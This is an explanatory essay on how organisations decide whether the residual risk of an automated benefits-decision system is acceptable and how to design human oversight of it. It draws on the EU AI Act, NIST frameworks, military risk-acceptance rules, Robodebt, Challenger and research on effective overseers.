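All these comparisons involve adding up harms and trading them against one another, which is hardest to defend when a harm is permanent. The best-known statement of precaution is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where governments at a UN conference agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

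*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives an economic reason for this caution. When people expect to learn more later, an action they can undo has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. An office can wait six months and still switch on its system, but if it switches the system on now and a tenant is evicted as a result, nothing it learns in those months can reverse the eviction.

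The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because action and inaction both carry risks and the principle would forbid both. The benefits office has this problem, because if it holds back every doubtful refusal for months of checking, some entitled applicants may lose their homes while they wait.

Precaution is more useful for choosing between safeguards. Until a caseworker has checked a refusal, the office could make interim payments to any applicant who faces eviction. These payments would keep a wrongly refused applicant housed. If the refusal was right, the office would lose some money, which it may be able to recover or can at least budget for.

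### What the EU AI Act and NIST leave open

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. Under Article 9(5), their measures must leave a residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, that is "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable", and van Lier and colleagues note that it does not fully determine the principles for making that judgement.

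Article 9 does give some direction. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then, where appropriate, add measures to control the risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. The requirement to judge each hazard and the total is useful because ten hazards that each cause six uncorrected refusals may all look tolerable, but together they cause 60, which exceeds the office's limit.

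"Technically feasible" sounds stricter than "reasonably practicable", since many precautions are feasible but extremely expensive. However, under Article 9, providers should also strike an appropriate balance in carrying out its requirements, which leaves them some room to consider cost.

Under Article 9, the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may sell the same system to many offices. A level of risk acceptable in an office with few irregular earners may not be acceptable in one with many. The benefits office therefore needs its own acceptance criterion, even if it buys a system that complies with the Act.

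NIST's framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST deliberately leaves the acceptable level to organisations, communities, regulators and sector norms. (Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models similarly define their own acceptance criteria.) NIST could hardly have set one level for both a film recommender and a medical device. But "readiness to bear risk" fits the benefits office badly, because the applicants bear most of the risk. Managers who ask only how much risk the office can bear will think mainly of lawsuits and bad publicity.

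### Limited, justified and open to revision

Van Lier and colleagues (October 2026) propose that an organisation may accept residual risk only if the risk is limited, the organisation can justify it publicly, and the assessment remains open to revision.

A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm the system can do. To establish this, an assessor should consider how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and whether small harms could add up to a serious one, as well as likelihood and severity. The paper holds that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, but that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair.

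Whether a risk is justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. Even a small risk may be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users.

The assessment must stay open to revision because circumstances change. Van Lier and her co-authors give the example of playground equipment that was safe when it was built but burns children now that summers are hotter. For the same reason, they recommend introducing robots in stages, like a social experiment.

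These conditions include no figures, so an organisation still needs a limit or a calculation to decide whether 40 errors are few enough. The conditions are more useful for rejecting a system that has passed a numerical test. If all 40 errors at the benefits office fell on people with irregular payslips who had no quick way to appeal, the office would meet its limit but still fail to justify the risk.

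### Imposing a risk on other people

*A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (Hermansson and Hansson, 2007) distinguishes between the people who bear a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. A skier usually fills all three roles. At the benefits office, the managers decide, taxpayers and most applicants gain, and a small number of entitled applicants bear the harm.

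In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. If this right had no exceptions, ordinary life would be impossible, because nobody could drive a car. He therefore thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each benefits from being able to drive.

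This test is harder for the office to pass than a cost-benefit analysis, because a gain to taxpayers cannot make up for a loss to an applicant who gets nothing from the system. The office would have to show that people with irregular payslips are themselves better off with it, perhaps because they get decisions in days instead of weeks and can have mistakes corrected quickly. If the only gain is a smaller wage bill, the system fails Hansson's test. But his criterion is less definite than a calculation. Managers could claim that almost any risk works to an applicant's advantage if they count all the other public services that the savings help fund.

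Applicants who cannot refuse the risk have a stronger claim to protection. The office could let anyone ask for a caseworker to decide their application, although this helps only those who know about the choice and understand why it might matter. It could also compensate people when it later finds that it wrongly refused them. At the assumed €8,000 each, this would move some of the cost to the office, but the applicants would still have had no say in whether to take the risk.

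A low number of complaints would not show that applicants consider the risk acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues cite the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance (whether people go along with a technology) and ethical acceptability (whether they have good reason to). People may accept a system because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. An applicant who never learns that software made the decision, or that it was wrong, has no reason to complain about the software.

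### Deciding not to deploy

Any of these rules can lead to the conclusion that an organisation should not use a system, though an organisation that has spent years buying one may treat approval as a formality. According to NIST, when a system presents an unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage that risk sufficiently. Van Lier and colleagues suggest further testing, narrower use or stronger safeguards when developers do not know enough about a robot's behaviour, and not deploying the robot when they can't credibly limit the risk.

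If the benefits office can't provide a second review, it could let the system approve applications but not refuse them. The system would still pay about 3,200 applicants a week without delay, and caseworkers would decide the other 800. They would wrongly refuse some of these people, but with a fifth of their former workload, they would have more time for each file.

If the office can't reliably tell whether a refusal was wrong, it can't show that it meets a limit of 40 or any other number. It should not let the system refuse anyone until it can check.

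If the managers decide not to deploy the system, they still have to deal with the caseworkers' own errors, and should ask whether a second review of the caseworkers' refusals would also be worth €200,000.

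## Who may accept the risk, and on what conditions

The benefits office's limit of 40 has no effect until somebody compares it with an estimate and takes responsibility for the answer. That person needs the authority to refuse the launch, pay for another safeguard or stop the system later. The US armed forces choose the person according to how serious the risk is, while US federal agencies name one official for each computer system.

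### Sending graver risks to more senior officials

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's standard for making weapons and other equipment safe. Engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the harm and its probability, then look up the level of risk in a matrix. NDIA, a US defence industry association, published this version in a briefing:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
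|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Only negligible harms can rate as low. A catastrophic one rates at least medium, however improbable it is, until engineers eliminate the hazard.

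The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under Department of Defense rules from 2013, quoted in another NDIA briefing (2014), a program manager could accept medium and low risks. Serious risks went to the level of the program executive officer, who oversees several programs, and high risks to the component acquisition executive, who runs purchasing for a whole service such as the Air Force. The department moved this part of its rules into *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020).

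A manager who has to deliver one project on time has the most to gain from calling its risks acceptable. Someone more senior has less at stake in that project and more power to delay it, but knows less about it and depends on the project team's reports.

The way a team divides up hazards can even change who has to accept the risk. Suppose the benefits office used this matrix and rated wrongful refusals as critical. If the misreading of irregular payslips is "probable", the risk is high and must be accepted at the most senior level. If staff list each payslip layout as a separate hazard, each may be only "remote", so the project manager can accept it as a medium risk, even though just as many people are wrongly refused benefits. To prevent this, the office could rate the combined risk as well as each hazard.

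AcqNotes' *Element 7 "Accept risk and document"*, a page on a defence purchasing website, reproduces the standard's rules on acceptance. The right official must accept a known risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the system's users must formally agree before a serious or high risk is accepted. If accidents or user feedback later show that a risk differs from what people thought, an official must accept the revised risk.

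Since March 2007, the department has required that risk be accepted before any exposure to it. Under the same rule, the benefits office would need a signature accepting the risk before it began a pilot of 200 applications a week, because real people would receive those decisions.

### The authorisation to operate

US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). It covers security and privacy and is separate from NIST's framework for AI. An agency needs a valid "authorisation to operate" to switch a system on and to keep it running. NIST defines the authorising official as the person who formally assumes responsibility for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk to the agency or to individuals.

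According to *Security Authorization*, the security company Tenable's copy of a related NIST text, authorising officials either oversee the budget for such systems or are responsible for the work the systems support. The role is an inherently federal responsibility, so an agency can't delegate it to a contractor. Likewise, the benefits office should not treat the software company's assurances as an acceptance of risk.

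An official who controls the budget can pay for a second review of refusals, but also gets the credit for any savings. This conflict of interest is a reason to adopt the military rule that someone else must agree before an official accepts a grave risk.

Rise8, a US software company, explains that an agency can reuse another organisation's evidence through an "authorisation to use", SP 800-37's term for this arrangement. This could reduce the testing the benefits office needs to do if another office already runs the same system for similar applicants.

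An authorisation can have a termination date, so that the system has to stop if nobody reads the evidence. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* describes an alternative in which the official reviews the system at a set frequency and acknowledges each time that the risk is still acceptable. Regular review catches changes sooner, provided the official reads the evidence.

### What the record should contain

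The record should allow someone who was not involved to work out what the signer knew and agreed to. A short one for the benefits office could look like this:

| Entry | The office's record |
|---|---|
| Risk | The system will refuse some people who are entitled to benefits. We plan for 200 a year, of whom 40 will remain uncorrected after two reviews by caseworkers. Some could lose their homes. People with irregular payslips are most at risk. |
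| Evidence | A test on 3,000 past applications found no wrongful refusals, but could not rule out 200 a year. We assume that the first review catches 60% of errors and the second catches half of the rest. We have not tested this on live cases. Full legal advice is attached. |
| Alternatives rejected | A third review would prevent 20 more errors, at €10,000 each against an assumed harm of €8,000. Letting the system approve but not refuse would make 800 people a week wait longer for a decision. |
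| Permitted scope | The current software version, for up to 4,000 applications a week. No refusal goes out before both reviews. |
| Owner | The director of benefits, by name, who controls the review budget and can stop the system. |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027. Without a new signature, caseworkers take over all refusals the next day. |
| Void if | The provider changes the software; either review lapses for a week; irregular payslips exceed 7% of applications; staff find more than ten uncorrected wrongful refusals in a quarter; or a court or legal adviser concludes that the refusals are unlawful. |

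Readers can object to this on two points. The estimate is exactly at the limit, which leaves no margin if the reviewers do worse than the office assumes. The director also rejected the third review by comparing its cost directly with the harm, although a disproportion factor of three would require the office to pay for it.

The legal advice needs to be included because a manager can accept that a lawful process will make some mistakes, but has no authority to accept an unlawful process.

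### Robodebt and the missing decision

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it said people should not have received. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch between tax records and their declared income, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period their employer had reported, often a full year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging those earnings over 26 fortnights made it seem that the person had earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, and so owed money.

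The law based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), traced how officials dealt with this problem. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes a series of legal warnings:

- **2014.** Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
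- **February 2015.** The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, agreed that the departments should work on it.
- **March 2015.** The proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging. It stated that no new law was necessary and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved it.
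- **2017.** After a public outcry, a DSS lawyer advised that averaging was permissible "as a last resort", but cited no law to support this. By then, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people in the online scheme.
- **2018.** An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised DSS in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.
- **2019.** The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government stopped relying on it alone two months later.

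The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion.

The departments also kept legal advice from each other. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* reports that DSS did not urgently pass on the Clayton Utz draft, and that DHS then withheld the Solicitor-General's advice from DSS for six weeks.

Cabinet had the authority to approve the scheme but lacked the information to judge its legal risk. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in the budget submission from Morrison's portfolio, and ministers mostly worked from the finance department's summaries. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had done so in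 2017 by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people, including Morrison.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that some officials honestly believed averaging was nothing new, because DHS had long used it as a last resort in manual reviews. Two DSS officials at first thought the law needed changing but came to believe it did not. A bad risk can therefore be accepted even when some of the people involved are honest, which is a good reason to have lawyers from outside the project write the advice.

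An auditor, journalist or member of parliament could look for several signs of a missing decision:

- A warning disappears between two versions of a document, but the plan stays the same. In Robodebt, DHS still planned 866,857 reviews, and the forecast savings only fell from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion.
- Legal advice stays in draft for months.
- The organisation gives way in individual cases but keeps the rule. When a tribunal rejected averaging, DHS recalculated that person's debt and carried on averaging other people's income.
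- Managers answer every criticism by citing one favourable review, but the reviewer did not get the full story. DSS first gave the Ombudsman only the favourable 2017 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether the law has to change. It also recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why not. Officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that the government had made the recommended changes to Cabinet proposals. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 advice, thinks reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes.

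Another Australian welfare scheme shows that outsiders can find it hard to check a decision. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients would resume in late October 2026. They had been suspended for more than two years because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. The department said it was introducing IT changes, better guidance and training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. A published risk acceptance would let both sides argue about the evidence.

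### Challenger and the moving standard

An organisation can record every decision and still come to accept a risk it would once have rejected. In January 1986, the failure of O-ring seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven. NASA had known about problems with the seals since the late 1970s.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). Engineers found damage, analysed it, fixed what they could and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The shuttle then came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When they found worse damage, they compared it with what they had accepted the last time instead of with the original standard. Vaughan described this as "an incremental descent into poor judgment", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch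 Decision*.

According to Astronomy, Vaughan stresses that NASA staff followed all the prescribed procedures. The decision to launch did not require anyone to hide anything. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers warned about the cold weather before Challenger's last flight but did not have enough data to persuade managers that launching was unsafe. By then, the people with doubts had to prove the danger, when the people who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe.

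At the benefits office, managers might accept 44 uncorrected refusals one year because that is only 10% over the limit of 40. If each year's managers accept 10% more than the year before, the figure will pass 80 in the eighth year, although nobody approved a doubling.

An outsider can check whether limits on risk have loosened over time by comparing the latest acceptance with the first. It is a bad sign if the original limit no longer appears in the file, if staff now call a fault "expected" that they once investigated, if a temporary exception has been extended repeatedly, or if the main evidence of safety is that nothing terrible has happened yet. Requiring each renewal to quote the original limit would make loosening easier to notice, though managers could still decide to exceed that limit.

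### Liability, insurance and contracts

The person who signs off on a system usually gets credit for launching on time, while any harm may take years to emerge. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed Robodebt partly on an unrealistic timetable and on a senior official's unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver. It made findings of corruption against two officials in 2026, when both had retired, and referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. A penalty so late and uncertain will deter few managers.

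Liability could give organisations a stronger reason to be careful. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Someone harmed by a product has to show that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to by a court, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

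The Directive, however, offers little to a wrongly refused applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover a lost benefit payment, so an applicant would have to show, for example, that the refusal had caused diagnosed depression. Even then, the claim would normally be against the software company, because the Directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A claim against the office would have to rest on other law.

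The Directive also gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company that did not look for the defect could not use this defence. The duty to disclose evidence may lead managers to write less in the risk record if they expect a court to read it. Organisations can counter this by refusing to launch a system without a complete record.

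Insurers can also demand safeguards in return for cover, but some are trying to avoid covering AI risks instead. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude such risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which it defines as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses" (Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). If the benefits system wrote its own refusal letters, an insurer could argue that the exclusion applied.

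Some exclusions are broader. One quoted in Dubose and Van Houten's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, may still cover a business interruption that involves AI (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026). In July 2026, lawyers expected insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly, but nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

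Losing insurance cover could make a signer more careful, because the organisation would have to pay for any harm itself. But it would also remove an outsider with a financial reason to check the safeguards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should reward good risk management instead of excluding AI. That would work best if insurers could measure the risk, which is difficult for rare faults that affect thousands of people at once.

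A provider without insurance has a strong reason to pass the risk on to its customers. Suppose the software company's contract caps its liability to the office at €500,000, and a faulty update wrongly refuses 4,000 people. At €8,000 each, the harm comes to €32 million. If the office compensates everyone, it can recover less than 2% of that from the company.

A contract can also shift risk through its instructions. If the company requires a caseworker to check every refusal, it can blame the office for any error that gets through, even if the office never had enough caseworkers. Under the European Union's Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but this rule doesn't protect the office. The director should therefore know before signing which losses the contract leaves with the office, and should at least negotiate for notice of every update and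 the right to delay it.

### Giving affected people a say

Before Robodebt started, nobody consulted welfare groups about how it might affect people. In December 2016, three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister to explain that averaging produced wrong debts, that people could not find old payslips and that debt collection often began without warning. A meeting with welfare groups before the scheme's letters went out could have revealed much of this.

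The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting advocacy bodies before changing the social security system and consulting frontline staff while designing new programs. It also suggested a standing group to tell the government what claiming benefits is like. The benefits office could do all of this fairly cheaply, but managers can still ignore what they hear.

Affected people would have more influence if the office adapted the military rule on user representatives. A representative chosen by claimants' organisations would have to agree before the director accepted a grave risk. If the representative objected, the decision would go to someone more senior, with the objection attached. The representative would need access to the test results and time to study them. Even then, they could not speak for every applicant, because people with irregular payslips might be a small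 minority among claimants too.

The office could instead ask each applicant to consent, but consent means little when someone needs the money and has nowhere else to apply. Recital 43 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the party seeking consent is a public authority.

People can also agree to something without knowing its consequences. Some Robodebt recipients confirmed online that their income for the year was correct, as the letter asked. Nobody had warned them that DHS would then average that income and use it to raise a debt, sometimes for months when they had not worked.

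Consent is more meaningful if applicants can choose a caseworker instead without it taking longer, and if the office explains plainly what the system tends to get wrong. Even then, an applicant who chose the system would accept only the risk of a mistake, and would keep the right to have it corrected.

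## Designing the oversight structure

The benefits office's two reviews will catch wrongful refusals only if reviewers can recognise a mistake and have the power to correct it before the letter goes out. Wiener argued that being able to change a machine's course is not enough to avert a disaster, because people may not have the information they need to know that they should. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no sense of his body's position.

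Overseers must also have the power and information they need in time to act. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the counter-spell, he might have drowned before finding it. A stop procedure deep in a manual could likewise take too long to find.

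### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective overseer:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A caseworker has only a "pseudo-option" if a manager reverses every override.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. A caseworker needs to see the original payslip as well as the income the system recorded.
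- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. A caseworker whose bonus depends on the number of files closed may not.

Sterz and colleagues consider the four conditions necessary and jointly sufficient, but they deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a university admissions tool may only need the ability to disregard its advice and report problems. The conditions are therefore most useful for working out why a particular review is failing.

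A measure that helps with one condition can harm another. If caseworkers have to justify their decisions, they may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let a doubtful refusal stand. The office could avoid this by requiring a short reason for confirming a refusal too.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted these conditions in its guidance on oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The guidance, which does not interpret the law, warns against assuming that adding a person to the process will improve decisions, and against using oversight to excuse a poor system. The EDPS expects organisations to give overseers decent working conditions, enough time, and training that includes examples of the system failing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of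 AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, adds that stimulating work and autonomy help overseers stay attentive, although good job design cannot rule out conflicting interests.

The office can check whether its plan allows enough time for each second review. The reviews cost €200,000 a year for about 40,000 refusals, or €5 each. If a caseworker's time costs €40 an hour, that pays for seven and a half minutes per file. During testing, the office allowed its senior caseworkers half an hour per file, which would cost €800,000 a year. If seven and a half minutes is too short to compare the payslips with the system's record, the second review will catch fewer than half of the remaining errors, and the office will exceed its limit of 40.

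### Three layers of oversight

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions sees one file at a time, and may not notice that the system is misreading the payslips of a particular employer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that deals with this. It separates a task layer (the AI system, its task, its users and the organisation around them) from an oversight layer (the people, tools and rules for monitoring that work and intervening in it).

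The oversight layer has at least three parts. Real-time overseers check individual outputs and correct them before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns over days or weeks, and can have the system retrained or change how people use it. Compliance overseers check that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. All of them monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass problems they can't solve to another layer.

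One example is an AI tool that looks for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the images and decides on treatment. The risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

If the radiologist sees that the tool is wrong about a patient, she overrides it and corrects the report. Clinical safety officers track trends across patients, and a senior radiologist audits decisions. If a pattern emerges, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. A compliance officer could also use patients' reports to require retraining.

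The radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it. This saves time, and she is well placed to notice a mistake, but she may be too busy with the next patient to report it to anyone who could find the cause.

For the benefits office, the task layer is the AI system that decides 4,000 applications a week, the post room that scans the documents, and the rules and deadlines they work under. The oversight layer could look like this:

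| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Two caseworkers for each refusal | An analyst and a senior caseworker | A lawyer and an auditor from outside the benefits department |
| What they monitor | The original documents and the income the system recorded | Overturned refusals and appeals, by employer and type of payslip | Samples of refusals, complaints and the terms of the risk acceptance |
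| When they act | The documents do not support the refusal | Several errors share a cause, or irregular payslips exceed 7% of applications | More than ten uncorrected wrongful refusals come to light in a quarter, or a refusal may be unlawful |
| What they can do | Overturn the refusal | Send a whole category of cases to caseworkers | Suspend all refusals and reopen the risk acceptance |
| Whom they tell | The analyst | The director and the software company | The director and the director's superior |

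Filling in the template can expose timing problems. Suppose the office holds refusals for three days before posting them, and the analyst looks for patterns every Friday. If a faulty update arrives on Monday, the 160 refusals made that day will go out on Thursday, before the analyst has looked. The office would have to hold refusals for longer or have the analyst check every day.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They wrote the examples themselves, so the exercise shows the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but not that organisations using it do less harm.

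### Choosing when a person steps in

An organisation can involve people before, during or after an automated action. The main arrangements have different strengths:

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Can prevent harm to each individual | The action cannot wait, or there are too many to check properly |
| A person supervises and can interrupt | Lets the system work at full speed, with one person watching many actions | Harm develops faster than the person can respond |
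| A person reviews exceptions | Concentrates effort on difficult cases | Nobody flags the cases that go wrong |
| A person reviews actions afterwards | Causes no delay and can reveal patterns | The harm is permanent |

Some forms of oversight won't work, depending on how quickly a system must act and whether its mistakes can be undone. A person can approve a refusal letter before it goes out, but an emergency stop has to happen too quickly for that. Review afterwards may be enough for a mistaken payment, which the office can try to recover, but it comes too late for a tenant who has lost her home.

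At seven and a half minutes per file, approving all 4,000 decisions a week would take 500 hours, while approving only the 800 refusals would take 100. More severe harms justify more of this work. The office could therefore send payments immediately and check a sample later, but require approval for every refusal.

The office's hazard analysis requires the system to pass irregular payslips to a caseworker. But EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over the cases it can't manage, because it may not detect that it has reached its limits. A system that mistakes one good month for steady income will not flag that payslip as irregular. A safer rule would use information that does not depend on the system's reading of the payslip, such as a question on the form about whether the applicant's hours vary.

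Reviewing a sample afterwards would correct very few errors. If the office checked 5% of its refusals after posting them, and 40 of the year's 40,000 refusals were wrong, the sample would contain about two of the wrong ones. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure samples cover different groups of people.

### Higher risk and more human involvement

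A common recommendation is to involve people more closely as the risk rises. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate the system's influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings in a matrix. For the highest risks, they recommend "human-in-command", where a person makes the decision and the system only supports it. For medium and medium-high risks, they recommend "human-in-the-loop", where a person approves the output before anyone acts on it. For lower risks, the system can act under human supervision ("human-on-the-loop").

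Bank loans have been rated as high risk because the system strongly influences the decision and a wrong decision can do serious harm, so a loan officer should decide. Benefit refusals would probably get the same rating. Having a person decide is sensible in both cases, because the applicant can usually wait for someone to read the file.

But Kandikatla and Radeljić also apply their rule to self-driving cars, and recommend human confirmation or command for safety-critical manoeuvres such as avoiding a collision. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why this would not work. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit a pedestrian while the employee at the wheel was looking down. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, give the sequence:

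| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian but did not classify her correctly |
| 1.5 seconds | It first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | It gave the driver her first warning |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver took the wheel |

The warning came about one human reaction time before the impact, so it was useless. A driver who had been watching the road might still have braked in time, so the crash does not show that human supervision of cars is pointless. But if the system had needed permission to brake, it could have requested it only after predicting the collision, and waiting for an answer would have used up much of the remaining 1.5 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres each second.

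Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies, but their matrix doesn't account for the time available. Higher risk justifies more human work, but if the action can't wait, people have to do that work beforehand, by limiting where and how the system operates and testing its automatic responses, and afterwards, by examining what it did. Gaube and colleagues similarly suggest building guardrails before deployment for groups of interacting AI agents, which people may be unable to oversee in real time.

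Where one action is clearly safer than the other, designers can require approval only for the dangerous one. The benefits system, for example, could hold a doubtful refusal on its own but would need approval to send it. The choice is harder for a self-driving car, because failing to brake for a real obstacle can cause a crash, but so can braking sharply for one that isn't there.

### Independence, escalation and the authority to stop

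Overseers may be formally allowed to intervene but unable to do so in practice. EDPS describes a system that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the system, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

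In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm instead of using teachers' predictions. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Overseers may also share their employer's priorities. EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received AI recommendations about hiring or lending. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Sterz and colleagues warn of a similar conflict when a hiring manager must both find the best candidates and oversee the fairness of the process.

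At the benefits office, a team leader with a target for clearing the backlog should not also decide whether to suspend refusals. That decision should go to someone who reports to a different manager and has no such target. However, an outsider knows less about payslips than a caseworker does, so the office needs caseworkers to check individual files and outsiders to check whether the caseworkers are free to disagree with the system.

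An escalation route needs a named recipient, a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody replies. For example, a caseworker who finds the same misreading twice in a day could report it to the analyst, who must respond by the end of the next working day. The office holds similar refusal letters until the analyst responds, so that they are not sent unchecked when the analyst is on holiday.

The power to stop an automated system should match what each person can see. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, controllers can immediately ignore a tool's advice in their own sector, while supervisors watch the workload across several sectors. The office could let any caseworker hold one refusal, let the analyst hold a category of refusals, and let the auditor or a duty manager suspend all refusals. Only the director could restart them, after reading an explanation of what went wrong.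 This would make stopping easier than restarting, but some stops would be unnecessary and would keep people waiting for a decision.

### Who oversees the overseers

EDPS recommends regular external audits of the overseers as well as the system. It cites an audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. EDPS notes that this might reflect justified trust in the tool or a failure to think independently.

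The benefits office would learn even less from an agreement rate. If 200 of its 40,000 refusals a year are wrong, a perfect first reviewer would agree with the system 99.5% of the time, and a reviewer who upheld every refusal would agree 100% of the time. An auditor would have to check whether reviewers catch the wrong refusals, perhaps by adding known errors to their work. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictional threats onto X-ray screens, then telling screeners whether they missed one.

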